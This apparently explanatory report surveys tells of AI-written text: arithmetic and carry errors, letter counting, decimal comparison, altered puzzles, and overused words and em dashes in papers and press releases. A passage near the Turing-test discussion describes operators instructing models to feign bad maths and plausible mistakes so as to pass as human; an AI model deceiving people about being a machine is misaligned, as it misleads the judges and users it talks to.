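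Writing the numbers with commas raised accuracy on sums of seven to nine digits from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5, and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as spaces and hash signs, worked about as well, so the benefit came from grouping the digits, not from the familiarity of commas. Without separators, GPT-3.5 got only about 8% of sums right when the answer had more digits than either number being added. When its wrong answers to these sums had the right number of digits, the first three digits were always correct and the fourth was always wrong. People don't make errors in this pattern, but few judges would have known to look for it.

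Models that read single digits make mistakes too, so tokens are only part of the explanation. People add from right to left so that they know each carry before they need it, but a model writes its answer from left to right. 555555 + 444444 is 999999, but 555555 + 444445 is 1000000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. A model that answers without writing out intermediate steps has to work out all the carries before it writes anything.

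Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested how well leading models of 2025 could add. They asked for the sum of two random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and told the models to write only the answer. By then, models from Google and OpenAI had won medals in international mathematics competitions. Yet every model without access to code became clearly less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

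Two types of mistake accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, it might write 5679006 instead of 679011. GPT-4o usually shifted a number by three places and Gemini by one, which fits the size of their number tokens.

The other type is what Bie and colleagues call a close carry error. The digits in a column add up to 9 and the model carries a 1 anyway, or they add up to 10 and it doesn't. These errors looked much like independent accidents. If each such column goes wrong with probability p, and a sum has n of them, then:

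P(no close carry error) = (1 − p)^n

About 19% of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10. If p, the chance of an error in each of these columns, is 1%, a model would avoid such errors in about 96% of 20-digit sums and about 83% of 100-digit sums. So a model that is very reliable at each step can still often get a long sum wrong.

Multiplication is harder because it needs several intermediate results at once. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) uses the example of 592 × 392. The first digit of the answer is easy to guess, since 600 × 400 is 240,000. The last digit is easy too, because 2 × 2 is 4. The digits in between depend on three partial products:

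- 592 × 2 = 1,184
- 592 × 90 = 53,280
- 592 × 300 = 177,600

In the tens column, 8 + 8 + 0 makes 16, which carries a 1. The hundreds column adds up to 9, and the carried 1 makes it 10, so a 1 carries into the thousands column. The total is 232,064. Forgetting the carry from the tens column gives 231,964, which is 100 too small, an error of 0.04%.

Models' mistakes mostly look like this. In the 2024 experiment, small models from Meta and Mistral confidently predicted the correct first digit, although they almost certainly hadn't carried out the multiplication. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) found that two other small models, after training on the task, got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time but the middle ones only about 10% of the time. According to *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026), the larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had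 more trouble with carries, and more of their wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten up to 100. The paper takes this as indirect evidence that bigger models use something closer to long multiplication and rely less on memory.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that the wrong answers of a small Qwen model released later were only 1.1% off on average. But when the model got the tens digit wrong, its digit and the correct one were both even or both odd 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Small models from Google and Meta didn't show this pattern. A judge couldn't see it in a single answer, but it suggests that a model's errors can differ systematically from a person's even when their size is plausible.

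More training on finished answers doesn't necessarily help. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes an experiment in which models with 2 to 12 layers all stayed below 1% accuracy when multiplying two four-digit numbers. Standard training never taught them to store early results for computing later digits. The paper behind that story, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), examined a model that learned the task after training with intermediate steps, and found that it had learned to connect distant digits in the way multiplication requires.

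How a model represents numbers also greatly affects its accuracy at arithmetic. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, trained very small models that differed in how they encoded numbers. The model with ordinary tokens got 29% of products exactly right, the one with a token per digit got 78%, and the one that encoded each number as a single token containing its binary form got 98%.

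### Written steps, reasoning and calculators

The simplest remedy is to let the model write out its steps. Each result then becomes part of the text, so the model can use it in the next step instead of doing everything at once. When Singh and Strouse had GPT-3.5 copy out the numbers with commas before adding them, it did almost as well as when the numbers already had commas.

A model that writes out its steps can still make slips. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 using long multiplication. It got both partial products right, 558 and 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. After further reinforcement learning, it got the addition right.

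Reasoning models made it routine to work through problems in many written steps. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Two months later, in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that o1 had trouble with numbers of more than nine digits, whereas GPT-4o had struggled with four. Deng still considered this a major flaw, arguing in the University of Waterloo's copy of the interview that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily move on to ten, while models often can't. His point about reasoning is fair, but the flaw matters less in a conversation, where hardly anyone would multiply nine-digit numbers.

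Kreitner and colleagues compared models with reasoning turned up and turned down on numbers with as many as 15 significant digits. This is how often some of them got a product exactly right:

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Maximum reasoning | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 21, rising to 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 22, rising to 5,789 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 12, rising to 6,921 |
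| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 101, rising to 11,901 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 was the worst of these four models, and with maximum reasoning it was easily the best. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on a setting that the person talking to it may not see. GPT-5's working was so long that one multiplication would have taken almost a minute and a half at 100 tokens a second. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators, but they couldn't check whether the companies' systems used them anyway, so they treat the scores for GPT-5 and Gemini as upper limits.

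Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak reported in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (April 2026) that the models they tested often had close to zero accuracy on multiplication problems with a difficulty score above 100. The score is the total number of digits in the two numbers multiplied by how many of those digits aren't zero. For example, 47 × 36 scores 16 (4 × 4), and two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100. The models could read the numbers almost perfectly as text, in a picture or in a recording, so a judge would gain little by sending a photograph of the problem.

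Newer models do much better. In *LLM Mental Math*, GitHub user sanand0 (2025) has given 67 models the same seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which has a difficulty of 324 on Balter and colleagues' scale. In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models got six of the seven right, and no model got the last one. *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, a write-up of that run, reports that average accuracy across all models fell from 96% on the smallest problem to 10% on a product of two seven-digit numbers. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each made no errors in 35 attempts, five at each problem.

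This test was informal and had flaws. The 2025 answer key contained a rounded figure for the largest product, so an exact answer may have been marked wrong. The test also had only one problem of each size, and the largest problem used numbers whose digits run in order, so its product is more likely to appear in the training text. The improvement on the seven-digit problem is more convincing. Smaller and cheaper models still make mistakes. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10 of 35 right, and in October 2026 Bolton and colleagues reported overall scores of 25% to 61% for five small models on multiplication problems no larger than three digits by four.

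A company can also avoid the problem by giving its chatbot a calculator or letting it run code. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short program, and its accuracy stayed close to 100% however long the numbers were. Its remaining errors came from not using the program or miscopying its result. The model itself was no better at addition, but a person chatting with a product sees only the correct answer and usually can't tell whether the model or a tool calculated it.

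### The letters in "strawberry"

In 2024 many people asked chatbots how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The answer is three, but chatbots often said two. This mistake was an even better tell than arithmetic errors, because a child who can spell the word can count its letters.

The underlying weakness was already known. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI tested whether the model could restore words written backwards, such as "stcejbo" for "objects". It succeeded less than 1% of the time, even with solved examples in the prompt. It did better at other puzzles, restoring 67% of words that had a stray character between every two letters. The paper attributed part of the difficulty to tokens, which covered about 0.7 of a word on average. The model had to know which letters each token contained without seeing them separately.

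Spelling the word out gets around this, much as commas did for long sums. Once a model has written s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, each letter is normally a separate token, which makes counting much easier. Reasoning models can spell words out without being asked. Human intelligence tests give some idea of how much separating the letters matters. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave models from 2024, including GPT-4o, the working-memory part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which includes sorting a mixed string of separate letters and digits. The models' overall working-memory scores were at or above the 98th percentile for people, and several reached the maximum. So these models could handle letters very well when they received them one at a time.

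Because the answer is so well known, a correct count for "strawberry" is poor evidence that a model can count letters. A judge would do better to ask about a long, uncommon word or a made-up one. Counting errors also continued after that example became famous. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, which appeared in January 2026, takes its title from a failure by one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. It argues for measuring a model by the largest problem size up to which it makes no errors. That standard is useful here because a model that is right 99% of the time may still fail on something no adult would get wrong.

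### Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?

Another question from 2024 asked which is larger, 9.11 or 9.9. Chatbots often chose 9.11. A likely reason is that 9.11 comes after 9.9 in some kinds of text, such as software versions, numbered chapters and dates. Treating the digits after the point as a whole number also makes 11 look bigger than 9. Children learning decimals make the same mistake, so it is a sign of a machine only if the other party is supposed to be a numerate adult.

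Models had become good at comparing numbers in general by 2025. Kreitner and colleagues asked them to find the smallest or largest number in a list, and every model got at least 95.8% right, even with reasoning turned off. Results for sorting a list were almost the same. But when asked to choose the interval that contains a number, Llama 4 Maverick scored 76% and DeepSeek v3.1 without reasoning scored 81%.

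These results show that comparison errors had become rare in most models, but they don't quite settle the question about 9.11. The numbers in the test varied greatly in size, so many pairs would have been easy to tell apart. A better test would use hundreds of new pairs in which the smaller number has more digits after the decimal point, asked casually rather than as a mathematics test.

### The man, the goat and the boat

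Models sometimes give the answer to a famous puzzle even though the question has been changed. In one such puzzle, a man must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. He can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat with the cabbage. Abhijit Mahabal, an engineer at Pinterest, asked ChatGPT how a man and a goat could cross a river with a boat. They can row across together, but ChatGPT had the man go back and forth and finally take "the cabbage" over, though Mahabal hadn't mentioned one.

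Hofstadter forwarded this example to Gary Smith, the economist who had earlier suspected OpenAI of correcting published mistakes by hand. Smith tried the question on three chatbots in May 2024 and published the results in the Mind Matters article *A Man, A Boat, and a Goat — and a Chatbot!*. ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 had the man bring the goat back and, after two more crossings, rejoin it on the side where they had started. Microsoft's Copilot had him leave the boat on the far bank and walk back across the river. Google's Gemini used four trips, and its answer included the claim that these ensured the goat was never alone, although the second step left it alone.

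Smith concluded that language models don't understand what words mean, and that training on more data won't change this. One attempt with each of three chatbots can't support such a broad conclusion, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model by then. The puzzle was still an excellent way to spot a machine. People also answer familiar questions from memory, as the Moses illusion shows, but they rarely add a cabbage that the puzzle didn't mention.

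Mahabal's question has been in print since 2024, so a judge has to change the puzzle again, perhaps by adding a bridge or a second boat. In 2026 people also circulated a question that didn't come from any famous puzzle, which asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash very close by. Some chatbots recommended walking, which is sensible for most short trips, but the car has to be there to be washed. By that summer the best models could multiply nine-digit numbers, but better arithmetic had evidently not stopped chatbots from answering a more typical question instead of the one asked.

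### When the right answer gives the machine away

Models were better at arithmetic than people working in their heads well before they were reliable at it. The working-memory tests that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used include spoken arithmetic problems and repeating strings of digits, and GPT-4o's combined score was at or above the 98th percentile. Deng found that it struggled to multiply four-digit numbers, but few people could do that in their heads either. The wrong answers were suspicious because the model gave them instantly and without any hedging.

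Leading models now usually get the answer right, so Turing's original worry that accuracy would give a machine away applies again. An unaided person couldn't give the correct product of two nine-digit numbers within a few seconds. But people chatting online may have a calculator open, so one right answer doesn't prove that the other party is a machine. Suppose 90% of machines and 10% of people would reply with the exact product. The likelihood ratio is then 9, which raises a 50% prior probability of a machine to 90%. If half of those machines are told to hide their ability, the ratio drops to 4.5 and the probability to 82%.

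An operator can easily hide a model's skill at arithmetic by telling it to behave like someone who is bad at maths, as people running modern Turing tests have done with other human traits. A made-up mistake still has to be believable, as the 30-second pause and single missing carry in Turing's dialogue are. But if a stranger asked them to multiply two nine-digit numbers, most people would ask why the stranger wanted to know rather than give a wrong answer.

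## "Delve" and other overused words

Before ChatGPT, scientists hardly ever used the slightly bookish verb "delve" in their abstracts. In 2023 it suddenly became popular there, along with "intricate", "underscore" and "showcase". One medical abstract from that year described "meticulously delving into the intricate web" connecting two risk factors. The spread of these words is easy to measure across millions of abstracts.

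### Counting excess words

The usual method comes from research on deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number that earlier years would have predicted. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, did the same with words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they took the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022 and continued the trend for two more years:

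expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word was in decline, the projection holds it at its 2022 share, which makes the estimate of excess more conservative. The projection leaves out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have influenced word use that year. Excess is measured both as a ratio, the observed share divided by the expected share, and as a gap, the observed share minus the expected share.

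The ratio for "delves" was 28, so the earlier trend accounts for only one in every 28 abstracts that used the word in 2024. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) puts the word's frequency in the same database at 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 and 14.38 in the first months of 2024, a 68-fold rise. This is larger than Kobak and colleagues' ratio partly because it includes growth from before ChatGPT and partly because the data stop in early May 2024, close to the word's peak.

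Even then, "delves" was rare. The abstracts average about 195 words, so 14 extra uses per million words is roughly one in every 360 abstracts. Most abstracts written with a model's help would not contain the word, so its frequency is a poor guide to how many such abstracts there were.

Common words are more useful for estimating how many abstracts models have processed. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that models had processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues then counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. The share was 13.6 points higher than expected for a group of 291 rarer words, and 13.4 points higher for a separate group of ten common ones, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably". They averaged the two figures and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts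 published in 2024, or about 200,000 papers.

Vocabulary doesn't normally change this much. Between 2013 and 2019, no word had a gap of more than one point. The pandemic produced 190 excess words in 2021, nearly all related to the pandemic itself, such as "remdesivir". Nearly all of the 454 excess words in 2024 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs.

A gap understates the number of assisted texts, because some of them would have contained the word anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this. Let β be the share of texts that a model helped with. The observed share of texts with the word is then a mixture:

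observed = (1 − β) × human share + β × machine share

Nobody knows the machine share, but it can't be more than 1. Putting 1 in its place and solving for β gives a minimum:

β ≥ (observed − human share) / (1 − human share)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against an expected 33%, so the formula puts the share of assisted abstracts at a minimum of 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. With a large enough group of words, nearly every assisted text contains at least one, and the minimum comes close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues applied this method to the full text of about 1.2 million biomedical papers and estimated that 52% showed signs of assistance in 2024 and 89% in December 2025. The projection of expected word use becomes less reliable with each year after 2022, but surveys of researchers also report widespread chatbot use. The later decline of "delve" was therefore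 not due to scientists giving up chatbots.

### Why models favour these words

The evidence suggests that models don't overuse words like "delve" simply by repeating their training text. When Juzek and Ward had GPT-3.5 write abstracts from summaries of real papers, "delves" appeared 183 times per million words. It appeared about three times per million in scientific preprints and less than once per million in news and on Wikipedia. This evidence is indirect because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3.5's training text, but no likely source comes close to 183 per million.

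Another popular theory was that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and reached ChatGPT through workers in Africa who rated its answers. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of English from around the world. That doesn't refute the theory, because most national varieties in the collection have only about a million words, and a word used once or twice per million would barely appear.

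Juzek and Ward mainly suspect the human ratings used in post-training, where people choose the better of two answers. If hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality, even a slight preference, repeated over many comparisons, could lead a model to overuse those words heavily.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" rose from 4 uses per million words in the base version to 125 in the post-trained one, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51. Of 32 words that earlier research had named as overused, 28 were more common after post-training. This is good evidence that the overuse arises in post-training, but that stage also includes training on example answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the ratings are the cause.

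To test the ratings, Juzek and Ward checked whether people prefer these words. Their first study, with participants in India, found no overall preference, and people tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. The second study recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words and one with few. After careless participants were excluded, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of the words.

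The test that found that result significant treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. The paper also fits a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. By that measure, 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which could easily be chance.

The pairs also left out "delve" and 20 other notorious words, because participants might have recognised them. The experiment therefore can't show whether raters ever liked "delve". Where the wordier version included "nuanced", people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because the word had also become notorious. Raters in 2022 wouldn't have had this prejudice, and nobody can now repeat the test on people who have never heard of the words ChatGPT overuses.

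### Some words fell and others kept rising

Geng and Trotta's study of preprints had already found "delve" and "intricate" in decline by the end of 2024. The conference papers that Kosch and colleagues examined carry the story on to 2026. These are the rates per 10,000 words for two of their marker words:

| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delve | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Underscore | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

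Use of "delve" rose ninefold and was back at its original level two years later. "Intricate", "realm", "unveil" and "showcase" also rose and fell back, while "emphasize", "nuance", "enhance" and "underscore" rose and stayed high. Of 17 marker words from an earlier study, 11 had more than doubled in use by 2024, but only six were still at double their original level in 2026. Readers or software relying on a word list from 2024 would miss much of the machine-assisted writing of 2026.

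In 2024, papers that never mentioned language models used "delve" 0.59 times per 10,000 words, not far below the 0.76 in papers that did, so the peak did not come only from papers about chatbots quoting chatbot output. The figures for 2026 come from a single year's conference and could be unusual.

### Did the models change, or did authors delete the words?

Geng and Trotta think authors were mainly responsible. In *Human-LLM Coevolution* they point out that "delve" began to fall in April 2024, just after researchers had named it and a month before OpenAI released GPT-4o, which other researchers had credited with the decline. They also note that the papers naming "intricate" attracted far more citations than their own earlier paper, which had named "significant". "Significant" kept rising, as one would expect if authors deleted only the words they had heard about. But it is also a much more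 ordinary word, which few people would think to delete. The timing argument also assumes that ChatGPT's writing did not change until GPT-4o, although companies adjust their models between major releases.

Tests of the models themselves are more informative. Juzek and Ward repeated their abstract-writing exercise with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, and saw no noticeable difference when they tried the full model on a smaller sample. Comparing its rates with GPT-3.5's helps to separate the two causes:

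| Word | GPT-3.5, per million words | GPT-4o mini, per million words | In conference papers, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delves | 183 | 23 | Fell |
| Intricate | 163 | 316 | Fell |
| Realm | 11 | 55 | Fell |
| Showcasing | 30 | 58 | Fell |
| Underscore | 18 | 1,365 | Rose |

"Delves" fell by 87% from one model to the next, so it would have become rarer in papers even if no author had edited anything. The enormous increase in "underscore" would likewise explain why that word kept spreading. The newer model used "intricate" almost twice as often as the old one, yet the word became less common in preprints during 2024, most likely because authors struck it out or told the model to avoid it. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to avoid certain words, it used them less often but didn't drop them completely.

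This evidence is good for 2024 and weaker for later years. Authors submitted the 2026 conference papers in September 2025, when many were probably using newer models that may also have dropped "intricate".

A study of Korean gives the strongest evidence that models changed. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) measured excess words in 398,296 abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. The method found almost no excess words when tested on 2022, before ChatGPT could have had an effect, and none in 2023. Korean marker words began to rise in late 2024, about a year after English ones.

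By 2026 the first Korean markers were already receding, and others had replaced them. Lee had five models from three companies write abstracts for papers from 2019. The table gives the percentage of abstracts containing each word, for real papers and for four of the models:

| Korean word for | Real, 2019 | Real, 2025 | Real, 2026 | GPT-4o mini (2024) | LG's EXAONE 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) |
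|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 4 | 12 | 8 | 77 | 72 | 6 | 20 |
| Explore | 2 | 5 | 3 | 33 | 72 | 2 | 6 |
| Emphasize | 4 | 9 | 6 | 35 | 53 | 4 | 12 |
| Suggest | 5 | 13 | 22 | 16 | 27 | 27 | 41 |

In their use of the first three words, the American and the Korean model from 2024 resemble each other far more than OpenAI's older model resembles its newer one. Models released around the same time shared the habit even when they came from different companies. Real abstracts moved in the same direction. "Contribute" and "explore" are such ordinary words that few authors would have thought to remove them.

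These results need caution because Lee tested only two models from 2024, chose the receding words because they had peaked early, and used 60 to 100 abstracts per model. GPT-4o mini also wrote shorter abstracts than the others, though that should have lowered its figures. The pattern is less clear for "suggest", which EXAONE already used as often as the newer OpenAI model.

In Lee's tests, the frequency of "suggest" also depended on what the model was asked to do. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote abstracts from titles alone, 27% contained the word. When it polished real abstracts from 2019, the share rose only from 9% to 11%. When Lee presented the same abstracts as rough drafts to rewrite, the share reached 23%. A marker word can therefore become rarer because authors start asking for lighter edits, even if the model and the authors' own taste stay the same.

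Authors' editing skill may also explain some differences between countries. Kobak and colleagues' minimum estimate for 2024 was about 5% for Britain and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Researchers who write in a second language have more reason to ask for help. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may also be better at noticing and removing unnatural words, and counting words can't separate these two explanations.

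In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) examined 3.8 million answers posted on 170 question-and-answer sites from 2019 to March 2024. Use of 56 marker words ended up about 14% above its earlier trend. Among 1,000 lists of ordinary words of similar frequency, the largest rise was about 7%. On the third of sites where people edited answers least, the marker words rose about 29% relative to ordinary words, while on the most edited third they didn't rise at all.

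Deletion after posting can't be the main reason for the difference, because Liu found the same pattern among answers that nobody had ever edited. The difference followed how often people revised their own answers, not how often others revised them. Careful writers may have used chatbots less or cleaned up the text before posting, but Liu has no data on who used a chatbot. "Delve" itself didn't become more common on these sites, so even at its peak in scientific abstracts it would have been little help in spotting a machine-written answer about software or board games.

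Changes in the models explain much of the fall in "delve" and most of the Korean turnover, while authors probably drove the early fall in "intricate". The models still overused some set of words, however. GPT-4o mini wrote "delves" about 70 times as often as the average biomedical abstract, and it had come to overuse "underscore" far more than GPT-3.5 ever overused "delve".

### When people start talking like the models

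A marker word also becomes a weaker tell if people adopt it. Lee describes a study in which Yakura and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of hours of podcasts and academic talks. They found that the use of words ChatGPT favours, including "delve", rose abruptly in spontaneous English speech after ChatGPT's release. They estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT using a synthetic control, a comparison series blended from others to match the real one before the release. People sometimes read talks from scripts that a chatbot helped write, but this is less likely to explain the rise in unscripted conversation.

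A word can become a much weaker tell when people start using it more, because the human rate is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. "Delves" averaged about 0.32 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts over the past half-century. GPT-3.5 used it 183 times per million words, which gives a ratio of roughly 570, and GPT-4o mini used it 23 times, which gives about 70. If people came to use the word twice per million words, GPT-4o mini's ratio would drop to about 12 even if the model stayed the same.

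But human imitation probably doesn't explain much of the rise of these words in scientific papers. People would tend to pick up words one at a time, whereas the marker words arrived together. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), 59.3% of the papers that used "delve" in 2024 also used "underscore", compared with 1.3% in 2022. Lee found a similar pattern in Korean, where abstracts containing the new markers were less likely to contain a plain verb for "look at" that was going out of use. Both patterns are what we would expect if models had rewritten whole texts.

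Imitation is harder to rule out for words whose use is still rising. The Korean word for "structural" appeared in 3% of abstracts in 2019 and 15% in 2026, but none of Lee's five models used it in more than 6% of theirs. Authors may have started using it themselves, or they may have used models or prompts that Lee didn't test. Holzwarth and colleagues accept that some people copy the models' words while others avoid them, and that nobody knows which effect is stronger. For "delve", avoidance seems to have been the stronger effect, at least in the conference papers, where by 2026 the word was slightly rarer than before ChatGPT.

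## Em dashes and stock sentence patterns

The em dash (—), which sets off part of a sentence, is probably the most famous tell. According to Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT Em Dash*, one of the earliest known complaints is a Reddit post of 2 October 2024. The poster asked whether anyone else had noticed how often ChatGPT used em dashes, and pointed out that keyboards have no key for them. By May 2025, according to Prospect's *Only chatbots use em dashes—or do they?* (2025), the em dash was already a byword for bland AI text.

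The em dash was a good tell partly because standard keyboards have no key for it. Most people need a shortcut or autocorrect to type one, so many never use it, while a model produces it as easily as a comma. Professional writers vary widely in their use of it. E. M. Freeburg, an independent researcher, found rates from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words across eight published essays. An em dash was therefore much stronger evidence of machine writing in a teenager's homework than in a magazine essay.

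### Why models used so many

Freeburg's *The Last Fingerprint* gives rates for twelve models from five companies, measured in February and March 2026. The models wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, first with no instructions about style. They then wrote them again with an instruction to use flowing prose and avoid markdown, the plain-text symbols that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. These are the em dashes per 1,000 words for seven of the models:

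| Model | No style instruction | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |

The human essays averaged 3.2.

Freeburg thinks models' em dash habit is left over from markdown. Models learn from a lot of markdown text, where dashes of various kinds mark list items and section breaks. When a model has to write plain prose, it drops the headings and bullet points but can keep the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation. Post-training then makes the habit stronger or weaker.

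The experiment can't confirm this, because Freeburg had no way to vary how much markdown the models learned from. The results only partly fit the theory. If the instruction doesn't cover em dashes, models should keep using most of them, but five of the ten models that used dashes cut them by roughly 80% or more. The theory attributes such differences to post-training, so it is compatible with either a high rate or a low one, as Freeburg concedes. The request for "flowing prose" may also have discouraged dashes directly. The samples were small, with ten essays per model in each condition and only three for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

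There are several rival explanations for why AI models use so many em dashes. The software engineer Sean Goedecke suspects the habit comes from the millions of older printed books that AI companies scanned for training. Lumley (2025), a biostatistician, relays an analysis by Maria Sukhareva that attributes it both to older books and to brevity, since a dash can take fewer tokens than other ways of marking an aside. Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, doubts the brevity explanation because a comma would often be just as short.

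None of these theories explains why GPT-4.1 used two and a half times as many dashes as GPT-4o, or why Llama used none, but a remark by Sam Altman might. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, he told the podcaster Theo Von that OpenAI had added more dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. The comment was casual and lacked detail, but Altman was in a position to know. Post-training seems to have determined how often the models used dashes, whatever made them able to use dashes in the first place.

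### Papers, press releases and newsletters

*em—ergence of the em—dash* (Czuma, 2026) examined 69,632 preprints on medRxiv, a server for health research. In each year up to 2023, about 4% had an em dash in the Discussion section. The share doubled to 8.0% in 2024 and reached 20.3% in 2025. In the Acknowledgments, which few authors would ask a chatbot to polish, the figure was 0.22% before ChatGPT and 0.46% afterwards.

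In 2025, among papers whose authors declared using AI to prepare the manuscript, 32.1% of Discussion sections contained an em dash, nearly eight times the rate before ChatGPT. A reader who relied on the dash to detect AI use would still have missed about two thirds of these papers.

Czuma attributes the delay until 2024 to slow adoption and improving tools. Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, because "delve" was already spreading through biomedical abstracts in 2023. The models that scientists used that year may have produced fewer dashes than later ones.

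Em dash use rose later still in congressional press releases. Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted em dashes in 146,239 releases from members of the US Congress. In each year from 2021 to 2023, about 13% of releases had at least one, compared with 24.8% in 2025. The 224 offices that published in every year nearly doubled their rate between 2024 and 2025, so newly elected members can't account for all of the increase.

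This study is weaker evidence than the first. A new Congress and administration took office in January 2025, and offices may have changed staff or tone as a result. The study also failed a check that Czuma had set in advance. Press releases normally open with a city name and a dash, which the software had to remove before counting. It left a dash near the start of about 5% of releases, above Czuma's limit of 2%. Later checks suggest that the leftover dashes didn't cause the rise, but Czuma treats the link to AI as exploratory.

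Em dashes also became more common in newsletters and on web pages. Brewster (2026), in *AI-Generated Substacks?*, found about one per 1,000 words in leading Substack newsletters before ChatGPT and nearly five in early 2026. In a Pew Research Center study of web pages published after ChatGPT's release, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that the rate rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in 2026. NPR's *Inside the unofficial movement to save the em dash from A.I* (2025) reported that some people who had always used dashes stopped, while others made a point of keeping them.

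### First on request, then by default

For a long time, telling ChatGPT to stop using em dashes didn't work reliably. In *Please make it stop using em dashes!*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, paying customers complained that the dashes came back a draft or two later. Freeburg's tests support these complaints. When the prompt banned em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words, more than the average human essay. With the same ban, it used 7.0 per 1,000 words when the essays were meant to be 5,000 words long.

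The fix that Altman announced in November 2025 applied only to users who told ChatGPT not to use em dashes in their custom instructions, which apply to every conversation. *OpenAI says it's fixed ChatGPT's em dash problem* (Perez, 2025) reported the news on 14 November. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* noted that OpenAI had not changed the default, and that some users replied to Altman with em dashes their chatbot had produced despite the instruction. OpenAI also had ChatGPT write an apology for ruining the em dash, and the apology contained an em dash.

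The default rate changed within months. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 used 1.4 em dashes per 1,000 words with no instruction, less than half the average in Freeburg's human essays. For The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (July 2026), journalists had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write new versions of the newspaper's articles from summaries. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers.

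The largest comparison comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that sells search-engine optimisation. *AI Tells* (Druck, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did in articles written before ChatGPT. Astra's rate was 95% below GPT-5's, which implies that GPT-5 used them about 2.4 times as often as people. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also well below the human rate, and Claude Opus 5 was close to it.

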